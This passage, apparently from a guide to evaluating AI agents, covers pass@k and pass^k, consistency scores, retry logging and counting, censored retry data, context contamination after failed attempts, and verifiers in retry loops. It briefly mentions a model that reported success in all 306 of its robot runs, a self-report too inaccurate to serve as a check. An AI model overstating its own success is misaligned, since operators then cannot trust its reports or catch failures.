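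Training can also change how failures are spread. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 other tasks, chosen because the untrained model passed them only some of the time. PyTorchKR reports that the success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks passed in all 20 runs rose from 38 to 107. The number passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no statistically significant difference in pass@5, although estimated pass^5 rose. The training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do.

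An evaluator who looked only at pass@20 would have concluded that the training achieved nothing. It is less clear how far the gain would carry over to other work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's blog post describes the benchmark as outside the range of the training tasks, while the notes published with the code say that both come from the same kinds of workflow and disclaim any result outside that range.

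### Small error rates and large k

Grading mistakes and test-machine faults affect pass^k much more than pass@1. Li and colleagues count server errors as failures. If these errors cut short 1% of runs, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 99% but a pass^20 of 82% (0.99^20).

Grading errors can distort the scores more. In the earlier hotel example, the judging model failed 5% of successful runs and passed 20% of failed ones. With that judge, an agent that always succeeds would get a pass^20 of 0.95^20 = 36%, and an agent that never succeeds would get a pass@20 of 1 − 0.8^20 = 99%. Wrongly failed runs lower pass^k, wrongly passed runs raise pass@k, and both effects grow with k.

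These calculations assume that errors occur at random across runs. An error in the answer key instead affects every run of its task in the same way. If a wrong key fails all correct runs on one task in a hundred, it lowers a near-perfect agent's score by about one percentage point, whatever the value of k. An evaluator who sees pass^k fall steeply should read some of the isolated failures before blaming the agent, because one failure among 20 runs may come from the agent, the server or the judge.

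Even without such faults, a small failure rate noticeably lowers pass^k. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so no harness affected the results.

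The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and had a pass@4 of 100% for the families. Their family pass^4, which measures consistent success over repeated runs and related questions, was between 80.5% and 92.4%. Four independent answers that are each right 96% to 98% of the time will all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The drop is about what occasional failures spread over many families would produce, and is quite unlike Opus 5's pattern on the office tasks.

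The exam doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues dropped any starting question that all five models answered correctly in all four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company whose agent handles only text should expect a different failure rate.

### Outcome consistency

Both pass@k and pass^k depend on how often an agent succeeds. Outcome consistency, the score that Rabanser and colleagues average over tasks, depends only on whether the outcome repeats. They derive it from the variance of a result that is either 1 or 0, which is p(1 − p) and is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. They divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1:

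1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency gives a full score to tasks that an agent never completes, which strongly affects the ThinkingBox results. MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 runs on 504 of the 507 tasks, so its outcome consistency is above 0.99. Opus 5, the best model in the test by pass@1, can score no higher than 0.94.

This affects how to interpret the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. That may be right, but the formula alone could produce the same finding. A weak model that succeeds 5% of the time on every task scores 0.81, while a stronger one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to compare models on tasks where their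 success rates are similar.

On GAIA, a general-assistance benchmark with three difficulty levels, consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. Rabanser and colleagues say that one might have expected the middle level to be the least consistent, with easy tasks mostly passing and hard ones mostly failing. The formula could again explain both trends. When an agent's success rate on a task drops from 90% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, and when the rate drops further to 10%, the score rises back to 0.64. As tasks get harder, a strong agent may therefore become less consistent and a weak one more consistent.

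The score also comes out too high when there are few runs, and the Princeton group ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds exactly half the time on a task, its true score is 0, and five runs can end in the following ways.

| Successes in 5 runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average score over five runs is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. An odd number of runs can't split evenly, and an uneven split looks like consistency even when it is due to chance. In general, a true score of S gives an average measured score of S + (1 − S)/N over N runs. With five runs, a measured score of 0.5 corresponds to a true score of about 0.375. The same formula applies to every model, so the bias should not change their order on average, but with five runs it shrinks the gaps between them by a fifth.

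The published scores may also be too favourable because Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability for models that are most accurate at a higher temperature. Readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so comparisons should use the scores from the conference version.

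The bias is easy to remove. Because p(1 − p) equals p − p², outcome consistency can be written as

1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2)

and the evaluator can use the unbiased estimate of pass^2 from the counts of pairs. For the booking log this gives 1 − 4 × (53.3% − 43.3%) = 0.60, whereas the original formula gave 0.68. A reader who has pass@1 and pass^2 can therefore work out the outcome consistency, and can also see whether the agent was consistently right or consistently wrong.

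## Counting retries

Unlike the booking agent in the earlier example, many systems in daily use retry a whole task after a failure, and several layers of software may each retry separately. A log therefore has to record the level and cause of every retry.

### Where retries happen

| Level | What happens again | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Network call | A client library resends a request that got no usable reply | Error code, request ID, waiting time |
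| Output format | The harness asks the model again after output it can't parse | The raw output and the parser's error |
| Single action | The harness or the agent repeats a failed tool call | Both calls, the error, and whether the first call took effect |
| Plan | The agent drops its plan and tries another route | The step that failed and the new plan |
| Whole task | The harness restores the starting state and begins again | The reason, and what the agent can still see of the earlier attempt |
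| User request | The user asks again because the first result was wrong | A link between the two conversations |

The log should also record each repeat's task, run, attempt number and outcome, and whether a library, the harness, the agent or a user started it.

Repeated network calls are the easiest retries to miss. Developers usually reach a commercial model through a client library, which is ready-made code for sending requests. By default, OpenAI's Python library resends a request up to twice after a connection error, timeout, rate limit or server error, and returns only the final result to the harness. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds its own retries. According to AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect by default retries recoverable errors indefinitely, with waits that grow from 3 seconds to about 25 minutes by the tenth request.

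When two layers of software both retry, their attempts multiply. Promptfoo's *Rate Limits* describes an evaluation tool whose scheduler retries a model call up to three times, while a lower layer retries each web request up to four times. If every attempt fails, one model call can become 4 × 5 = 20 requests, but the scheduler would log only three retries. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the lower layer's retry limit to zero, so that the scheduler makes and records every retry. Network retries don't change what the model writes, but they can use up a run's time. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a computer to work on software, one client allows ten tries of up to 300 seconds each, so a single call could take 50 minutes.

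The number of retries after unparseable output depends on the parser as well as the model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests how well models produce random samples, and retries up to five times after a refusal or a malformed, empty or out-of-range answer. In its real-world category, the small model Llama-3.2-1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 on almost none. In the text and code category, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model than Llama, had one of the highest retry rates, at 10.9%. *UnpredictaBench* attributes this to formatting quirks.

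A retry count has to include retries that the agent starts itself. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, the harness repeated a tool call up to twice after certain connection and input/output errors. It recovered from a brief fault in all 102 runs that had one, but the agent also recovered in all 102 without this help. Counting only the harness's retries would therefore show a large difference between two set-ups that recovered equally often. After a timeout, the log should also show whether the first call took effect, because a retry could repeat an action that was already completed. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) examines this risk.

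Rerunning a whole task can change the measured success rate. Inspect can rerun a task that ended in a software error, and it stores the original errors with the result. AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that rerunning tasks this way gives some kinds of input extra chances. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of runs, crashes in 25% because of its own bug, and gives a wrong result in the other 25%. If the harness reruns each crash once, the measured rate rises to 50% + 25% × 50% = 62.5%. A rerun is fair if the test machine caused the crash, so the evaluator needs to know the cause to decide which rate to report.

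Milletarì and Kundu argue that an agent should solve a task without the user having to ask again. These repeat requests are the hardest retries to count because most logs would record each one as a new run. A hotel, for example, could link such runs by booking reference.

### Retries by cause in a strategy game

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) sorted retries by cause in a game where two models try to destroy each other's base on a partly hidden board. On its turn, a model sends up to three actions in a strict data format, and the software allows three attempts to get a usable reply. Fifteen models played 54 matches. The table shows five of the models.

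| Model | Matches | Timeouts | API errors | Malformed output | Retries per match | Points per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | 7 | 19 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.14 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 9 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

MiniMax M3 and MiMo 2.5 Pro had the same number of retries per match, yet MiniMax ranked third of the 15 models and MiMo twelfth. Two thirds of MiniMax's retries followed timeouts, and Ricci attributes some of those to slow providers. All of Kimi K2.7's retries followed malformed output, which comes from the model rather than the provider. The ranking is only a rough guide because the models played so few matches and faced different opponents, but it shows that a high retry total doesn't rule out good play.

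Grok 4.3 had no retries, but it lost every match and had the highest share of illegal actions, 8.6%. The game discards illegal actions without a retry, so the retry count doesn't include them.

Models rarely failed all three allowed attempts. Ricci's totals imply that about 80 of the 108 turns with at least one retry recovered on the second attempt and nearly all the others on the third. The remaining two failed all three. The software then paused the match and restarted the turn, but the saved games don't record these pauses, so they don't show how long such a turn took.

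### How many attempts a success takes

Suppose that every attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The first success comes on attempt n if n − 1 attempts fail and the next one succeeds, so

P(T = n) = (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p

where T is the number of attempts needed. This is the geometric distribution. To find its mean, E, note that the agent always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the agent is back where it started, with E more attempts to expect. Therefore

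E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

An agent with a 50% chance of success per attempt needs two attempts on average, and one with a 20% chance needs five. These averages don't hold if earlier attempts affect later ones, for example through mistakes left in the context, as in *Why Retrying Fails* (2026).

Evaluators often can't observe this mean directly, because the harness stops after a few attempts. With a limit of three attempts, the two agents would have these results:

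| | p = 50% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on attempt 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Succeeds on attempt 2 | 25% | 16% |
| Succeeds on attempt 3 | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Fails all three | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Mean attempts, successful runs only | 1.57 | 1.85 |
| Mean attempts used, all runs | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| Attempts used per success | 2 | 5 |

An average over successful runs makes the two agents look nearly alike, at 1.57 and 1.85 attempts, because it leaves out the runs where the weaker agent did worst. With a limit of three attempts, this average can't rise above 2, however bad the agent is. As p approaches zero, the few successes become equally likely to fall on the first, second or third attempt, and the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

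Including failed runs gives averages of 1.75 and 2.44 attempts per run. These are the right figures for the load on the system, but they still depend on the retry limit. Dividing all attempts by the number of successes gives a figure that doesn't. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the limit is R attempts, a run uses (1 − (1 − p)^R)/p attempts on average and succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^R, so the ratio is 1/p for any R. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of models that write programs to move objects, measures token use in the same way, dividing all tokens, including those used on unsolved scenes, by the number of scenes solved.

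Dividing 1 by the success rate gives the average number of attempts needed only for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. If two tasks have success chances of 90% and 10%, they need 1/0.9 = 1.1 and 1/0.1 = 10 attempts, an average of 5.6, but their average success chance of 50% would suggest only 2. Dividing the total attempts by the total successes gives 2 with a limit of one attempt per task, 3 with a limit of three, and 5.6 only with no limit. As with pass@k, the evaluator should calculate the figure for each task before averaging. If the agent can never do one of the tasks, as may be true of the hotel's partial refund, the average is infinite, and the evaluator should report that task separately.

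In *UnpredictaBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a repeat on 10.9% of its text and code calls and averaged 1.41 attempts per call. If every attempt had the same 89.1% chance of success, the mean would be only 1/0.891 = 1.12. The calls that needed a repeat must have averaged nearly five attempts each, so the failures probably came from a few prompts that the model kept getting wrong.

### Runs that reach the limit

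When a run fails three times and stops, the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than three attempts. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, write C for the point where the run has to stop and record two things about each run:

- the smaller of T and C, which is the number of attempts used
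- a marker Δ, which is 1 if T ≤ C and 0 otherwise

They use the same notation to count interactions, such as tool calls, rather than whole attempts as in this example. The marker distinguishes a run that succeeds on its third attempt from one that fails on its third, since both use three attempts.

Suppose the hotel runs one booking task ten times. It allows four attempts in each of six runs and, to save money, only two in each of the other four.

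| Limit | Runs | Successful runs, by attempt | Runs without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 attempts | 6 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2 attempts | 4 | 1, 2 | 2 |

The ten runs took 22 attempts in total, and seven of them succeeded. This is an average of 2.2 attempts per run, or 3.1 attempts per success (22/7). The successful runs alone averaged 2.0 attempts.

The hotel can also plot a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each attempt, to see how much each extra attempt adds. If every run had the same attempt limit, the hotel could just count the successes, but here two runs stopped after their second failure and might have succeeded later. Counting those two as failures gives 60% success by the third attempt and 70% by the fourth, which is too low, while leaving them out gives 75% and 88%, which is too high.

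The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, uses each run for as long as it lasts. If r_n runs make attempt n and d_n of them succeed on it, the estimated chance of still having no success after attempt n is

S(n) = (1 − d_1/r_1) × (1 − d_2/r_2) × … × (1 − d_n/r_n)

and the cumulative success rate is 1 − S(n).

| Attempt n | Runs making it (r_n) | Successes (d_n) | S(n) | Cumulative success |
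|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.70 × 5/7 = 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 × 1/2 = 0.17 | 83% |

The last two rows are based on only three and two runs, so they are very uncertain. The table also gives the average number of attempts a run would use if all ten runs had a limit of four. Every run makes the first attempt and makes each later one only if it has not yet succeeded, so the average is 1 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 2.5. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of average, called the restricted mean, for how long agents delay an action that ends a 20-step episode.

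The estimate assumes that the runs with the lower limit would otherwise have done as well as the rest. If the hotel had given the lower limit to its hardest requests, the curve would be too high. Maor Lotan and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing at random which runs to continue.

Some runs end before the limit with a wrong result, perhaps because the system's own verifier accepted it. These runs are not censored, because the system would not have tried again. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same distinction for models answering questions under a token limit, sorting answers into correct, incorrect and cut off. In the hotel's curve, a run with a wrong result should stay in the total as a permanent failure. Treating it as censored would assume it had the same chance of later success as the runs still in progress at the limit.

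### Reading the curve

Evaluators can also plot a cumulative curve over steps instead of attempts. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of work with desktop software, Kimi-K2.6 had up to 300 steps per task. It had completed 17.0% of the tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181, and it completed no more after step 200. This kind of curve requires only one long run per task, because the evaluator just records the step at which each success occurred.

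*WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, instead reran its tasks under separate limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38.4 with 10 steps, 49.2 with 30, 49.6 with 40 and 49.5 with 50. Reruns take more computation, and chance can make the score fall as the limit rises, as it did here between 40 and 50 steps. But they capture any change in behaviour when an agent knows its limit, which cutting off a longer run can't.

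A curve can flatten even if agents don't get worse as they repeat a task, because most of the tasks still unsolved are hard ones. In the example with success chances of 90% and 10%, half of first attempts succeed but only 18% of second attempts do, although the agent's chance on each task hasn't changed.

Some studies leave first attempts out of the curve. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* reports recovery@k, the share of initial failures that the system solves within k retries. In the hotel's runs, seven first attempts failed and two of those runs succeeded on the second attempt, so recovery@1 is 2/7 = 29%, while cumulative success after two attempts is 50%. An agent that rarely fails at first can have low recovery because only its hardest cases need retries.

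### DrSai: one, five and nine retries

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DrSai*, tested a physics-analysis system with limits of one, five and nine retries. DrSai automates measurements, such as how often a short-lived particle decays in a particular way, for BESIII, a particle-physics experiment in Beijing. After a planning step, its agents work through twelve sub-tasks in order, including writing analysis code, running it on a computing cluster and fitting a curve to the results. When a sub-task fails, the agent can use the error message to try again. The team ran ten requests ten times with each of eight models, and compared success on each sub-task across the three limits.

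Most models improved as the retry limit rose, and Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-5.2 came close to 100% success on most sub-tasks. Under the lowest limit, the hardest sub-tasks required a script or a settings file. Models often passed the work to the wrong agent or chose variable names that were not in the data, and retries corrected many of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 gained little because it often failed to call a tool at all. GPT-4o usually called the right tool but gave it badly structured parameters, and it still failed some sub-tasks after all nine retries.

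In the geometric model, the retry limit has a large effect on a chain of sub-tasks. If each try at a sub-task succeeds 80% of the time, a chain of twelve succeeds in 0.8^12 ≈ 7% of runs with one try per sub-task. With up to five tries per sub-task, it succeeds in (1 − 0.2^5)^12, or more than 99%, of runs. But if the language model can never do one of the twelve, the chain fails under any limit, much as GPT-4o did.

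He and colleagues count a whole request as a success if the system produces both required plots, whether or not the measurement is right. Their rate for each sub-task covers only the sub-tasks that the system carried out, so a run that stalls early may not lower the rates for later steps. They call the limit nine "retries" in one place and nine "attempts" in another, so it is unclear whether the limit includes the first try. Software settings have the same ambiguity. A maximum of two retries allows three requests in OpenAI's library, while a maximum of three retries allows three attempts in Ricci's game.

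To find root causes, He and colleagues logged only the first failure in each sub-task and sorted the failures into eight types. One type, "refinement exhaustion", means that the agent reached the limit without success. This can't be the first failure, because the agent must already have failed for some other reason. It is a censoring marker and belongs in its own column of the log, next to the causes of the first and last failures. Recording both causes could help an evaluator distinguish an agent that repeated one mistake nine times from one that fixed several different problems before running out of tries.

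## What repeating a failed attempt does

Suppose the booking agent fails to find the cheapest cancellable room and the harness lets it try again. The geometric model used for counting retries gives the second attempt the same chance of success as the first. An error message might raise that chance, for example by showing the agent that it wrote a date in the wrong format. The failed attempt might also lower it, if the agent reads its own wrong conclusion in the context and builds on it. The failure is also a sign that the request is hard, so the chance of success was probably below average from the start. An evaluator who sees only that second attempts succeed less often than first ones can't tell whether the cause is the failed attempt in the context or the difficulty of the requests.

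### The context-contamination model

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Zhanfu Yang models the harm done by a failed attempt that stays in the context. An attempt consists of T tool calls and succeeds only if all of them do. On the first attempt each call fails with probability ε_0, so the attempt succeeds with probability p_0 = (1 − ε_0)^T. After a failure the error rate per call rises to ε_1, and every later attempt succeeds with the lower probability p_1 = (1 − ε_1)^T. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)^(K − 1), so

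P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)^(K − 1)

If p_1 equals p_0, this is the usual formula for pass@k with independent runs.

Yang applies the formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified after one attempt and 81.2% after three. Independent attempts with a 76.1% chance each would have reached 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%. Setting p_0 to 0.761 and solving for p_1 gives

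(1 − p_1)² = (1 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.761) = 0.787, so p_1 = 0.113

On this account, a failure cuts the chance of success from 76% to 11%. If each attempt takes eight calls, the error rate per call rises 7.1-fold, from 3.4% to 23.9%. With one call per attempt, it would rise 3.7-fold.

The formula's almost exact match to the 81.2% is no evidence for contamination, because p_1 is a free parameter and there was only one number left to fit. A model without contamination fits just as well. Suppose Verdent can never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solves each of the others 93.7% of the time, regardless of earlier attempts. One attempt then succeeds on 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of tasks, and three attempts succeed on 0.812 × (1 − 0.063³) = 81.2%.

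Two other coding agents in the same paper, which started every attempt afresh, show that differences in task difficulty alone can keep success rates well below what independence predicts. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, and OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%. If attempts were independent, the five-attempt rates would have been 86.7% and 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to task difficulty and treats them as a separate problem. But the contamination formula would also fit USEagent's two figures perfectly, with p_1 = 6.8%, even though nothing carried over between attempts. Nothing may have carried over in Verdent's case either, since the description that Yang quotes, "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", is compatible with a cleared context.

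The paper advises clearing the context before every retry. Yang calculates that Verdent would then solve 21% more tasks in three attempts. This gain follows from the assumption that p_1 is lower than p_0. If the remaining tasks are too hard for the agent, clearing the context will not help.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

More attempts would make the two models slightly easier to tell apart. After ten attempts, the contamination model gives 91.9%, while the mixture of solvable and unsolvable tasks still gives 81.2%. But a mixture with several levels of difficulty could also produce a curve that keeps rising, so a curve alone can't show which model is correct.

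A better test changes the context and holds the task fixed. The evaluator collects the runs whose first attempt failed, restores the environment to its starting state, and makes two kinds of second attempt from each failure. In one, the failed attempt stays in the context. In the other, the harness deletes it. With Verdent's figures, the two models give very different success rates for the second attempt:

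| | Failed attempt deleted | Failed attempt kept |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, all tasks equally hard | 76% | 11% |
| Solvable and unsolvable tasks, no contamination | 20% | 20% |

Only about 20% of the failed tasks would succeed on a second attempt because most of them are unsolvable. The first attempt fails on 23.9% of all tasks, made up of 18.8% that are unsolvable and 5.1% that are solvable but failed by chance. The agent would solve 93.7% of the solvable ones on a second attempt, or 4.8 of the 23.9 percentage points. If the experiment gave, say, a 20% success rate with the failed attempt deleted and 12% with it kept, both explanations would be partly right.

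The design needs two more groups. A third group should get an equally long context without errors, because a failed attempt makes the context longer, and length alone can make a model less accurate. A fourth should get only the error message, to measure how much the feedback helps. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) uses a similar design for single actions. It compares several ways of presenting a failed tool call to an agent, including removing the exchange and keeping it with guidance added. Each comparison starts from the same failure with the same preceding text, on software that reproduces every token, so any difference in the agent's next action comes from the presentation. The paper also mentions practitioners who give the opposite advice to Yang's and keep failed actions in the context so that the model sees that they failed and doesn't repeat them.

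### Models continuing from errors

The clearest evidence that errors in the context can cause further errors comes from an experiment with simple arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not count against it.

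When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect on turn 100. Smaller models had become less accurate by then, which Sinha and colleagues attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully prevent this drop, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

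Contamination exists, but it may be weaker in the reasoning models that now run most agents. The task also differs from a retry because the context contained no sign that the models' earlier answers were wrong, whereas a retry usually follows some sign of failure.

Agents leave errors in files and databases as well as in the context. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which stronger models take over command-line tasks that a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, has failed. Five stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when they took over from a failure. If the 26.3% covers the whole benchmark, part of the drop occurs because the tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed are harder than average. In a more informative comparison of three starting points, the models did best when they received only the altered environment, worse when they also received a summary of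 the earlier actions, and worst with the full list. The mistakes were another model's, and a model might treat its own differently.

The models also ranked differently at recovery than on the original tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the original tasks with 34.8% but third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks. A single-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will do with retries.

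### What to keep from a failed attempt

A system that retries can discard the failed attempt's context, its changes to the environment, or both. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that saves both at every step. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier step to return to and writes a summary of what went wrong, which the harness adds to the restored context. The test used 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first, and a run ended when that was the same requirement five times in a row.

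The researchers took 50 runs that had ended this way, made two copies of each, and told both copies to try a different approach. The agents that simply continued recovered in 8% of cases, and those that could go back recovered in 30%. Both copies had the same task, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, with GPT-5.4 as the model, to find out which part mattered.

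| After a failure, the harness | Success rate |
|---|---|
| restores context and files, and adds the summary | 87.8% |
| restores files and adds the summary, but leaves the failed attempt in the context | 65.9% |
| restores context and files, without a summary | 51.2% |
| restores the context and adds the summary, but leaves the files changed | 43.9% |
| restores nothing | 62.2% |

Leaving the failed attempt in the context lowered the score by 22 points. This looks like contamination, but a mismatch between the context and the files could also explain it. Once the harness has restored the files, the old context describes changes that no longer exist, and the agent may act as if they did. The opposite mismatch, restoring the context but leaving the files altered, gave a lower score than restoring nothing, so such mismatches are probably harmful in themselves.

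Clearing the context can reduce success if the agent keeps no summary of its failed attempt. An agent that went back to an earlier step without one succeeded less often than an agent that continued with its full context, presumably because it repeated the same mistakes. Restarting from the beginning can also discard good work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks, agents succeeded on 70.8% of tasks when they restarted with notes from earlier attempts, 78.7% when they continued, and 83.1% when they returned to a chosen step. On the 82 engineering tasks, however, restarting with notes did better than continuing.

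Advice drawn from failures can help an agent recover from a current mistake but hurt its performance when kept as a standing list. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. When the agent carried a standing list of advice in its context, deleting the lessons about past failures raised its average reward on new shopping tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. One agent with such lessons found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. The researchers also took 200 points where an agent had gone wrong and, from each, ran one copy with advice about that failure and one without. The advice raised the share that got back on track from 33.5% to 60.5%, as judged by a model that agreed with people about 82% of the time. The final task score, which doesn't depend on that judge, was higher with advice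 in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25.

### When to give up on an attempt

Some tasks still fail after many retries, even with more model calls or a fresh conversation. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, ran coding agents on 19 faults in SymPy, an algebra library. GPT-5.6 Luna had failed four tasks in all five runs of 30 model calls, and it solved none of them in 20 more runs of 60 calls. On four tasks where its replies had become repeatedly malformed, they discarded the conversation after three bad replies in a row and kept the files. None of the 20 runs with this change succeeded, compared with one of 20 with the usual harness, and the average cost rose by 57%. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from discarding the conversation, but they showed no sign of the large one that the contamination model implies.

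A harness can also stop an attempt early if a monitor predicts that it will fail. Jain and Vedam show why the benefit depends on more than the monitor's accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone, and that the monitor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of run. It stops 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If a fresh attempt with the remaining budget succeeds with probability p, the 50 restarts produce 50p successes, for a net change of 50p − 5. With the same monitor, restarting therefore gains 35 successes when p is 80%, breaks even when p is 10%, and loses 5 when a fresh attempt can't succeed.

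In general, if q is the chance that the current attempt would succeed, t the share of doomed attempts that the monitor stops and f the share of good ones it stops, the change in the success rate is

(1 − q) × t × p − q × f × (1 − p)

The formula assumes that, for a given task, the fresh attempt is independent of the abandoned one. An evaluator has to measure p separately for each type of task, because tasks that produce many alarms are often tasks where a fresh attempt would fail too.

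A limit on calls per attempt can do serious harm when an evaluator carries it over from one model to another. Jain and Vedam used 70 recorded runs to estimate the effect of abandoning an attempt after 16 calls and starting again, compared with letting it run for 30. The rule added 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, all from a single failed run. It subtracted 42.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, because that model often finished after the 16th call.

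### Retrying until a verifier accepts

All these systems need a way to decide that an attempt has failed. A system in daily use has no answer key, so it needs a verifier, the check it applies while working to decide whether to stop or try again. The DeepSeek model that reported success in all 306 of its robot runs would never have retried if its own report had been the verifier.

Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an older example with complete figures. Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for plans to rearrange a set of blocks, and 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. When GPT-4 also judged plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. Suppose a system uses this judge and keeps drawing new plans until it accepts one. Write p for the share of plans that are valid, a for the share of valid plans that the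 verifier rejects and b for the share of invalid plans that it accepts. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a valid plan with probability p(1 − a) and an invalid one with probability (1 − p)b, so

share of accepted plans that are valid = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

With p = 0.40, a = 1/55 and b = 38/45, the share is 0.393 / (0.393 + 0.507) = 44%. Even unlimited retries improve the result by only four points, because the judge accepts nine plans in ten, so the system rarely retries. If b were 5%, the share would be 93%.

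In the actual loop, GPT-4 revised its plans in response to its own criticism, and 55 of the 100 final plans were valid, which is better than 44%. Revision may have produced better plans than fresh draws would have. The 38 in 45 probably also overstates how lenient the judge was with first plans, because the loop ends when the judge accepts a plan, and the figure covers only the plans left at the end. It omits the invalid plans that the judge caught early. A b of 54% on the first plans would explain the 55% without any benefit from revision. With a sound validator, a program that checks each plan against the rules and returns the errors it finds, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid.

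*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) argues that repeated attempts can make a weak model match a strong one only if the system recognises the correct answer when it appears. Earlier research had suggested that a weak model could catch up by trying often enough, because the share of tasks with at least one correct answer keeps rising as a model makes more attempts. However, unit tests and judging models sometimes pass a wrong answer, and the system then stops, so allowing more attempts doesn't help.

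Retries do the most damage on tasks that the agent can't do, because every accepted answer is wrong and each retry is another chance to accept one. If the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the chance of accepting a wrong answer to an unsolvable task rises from 10% with one attempt to 88% with a limit of 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20). With a high limit, the hotel would usually be told that the partial refund had gone through when it had actually failed, whereas a low limit would usually let the hotel learn of the failure and pass the refund to a member of staff.

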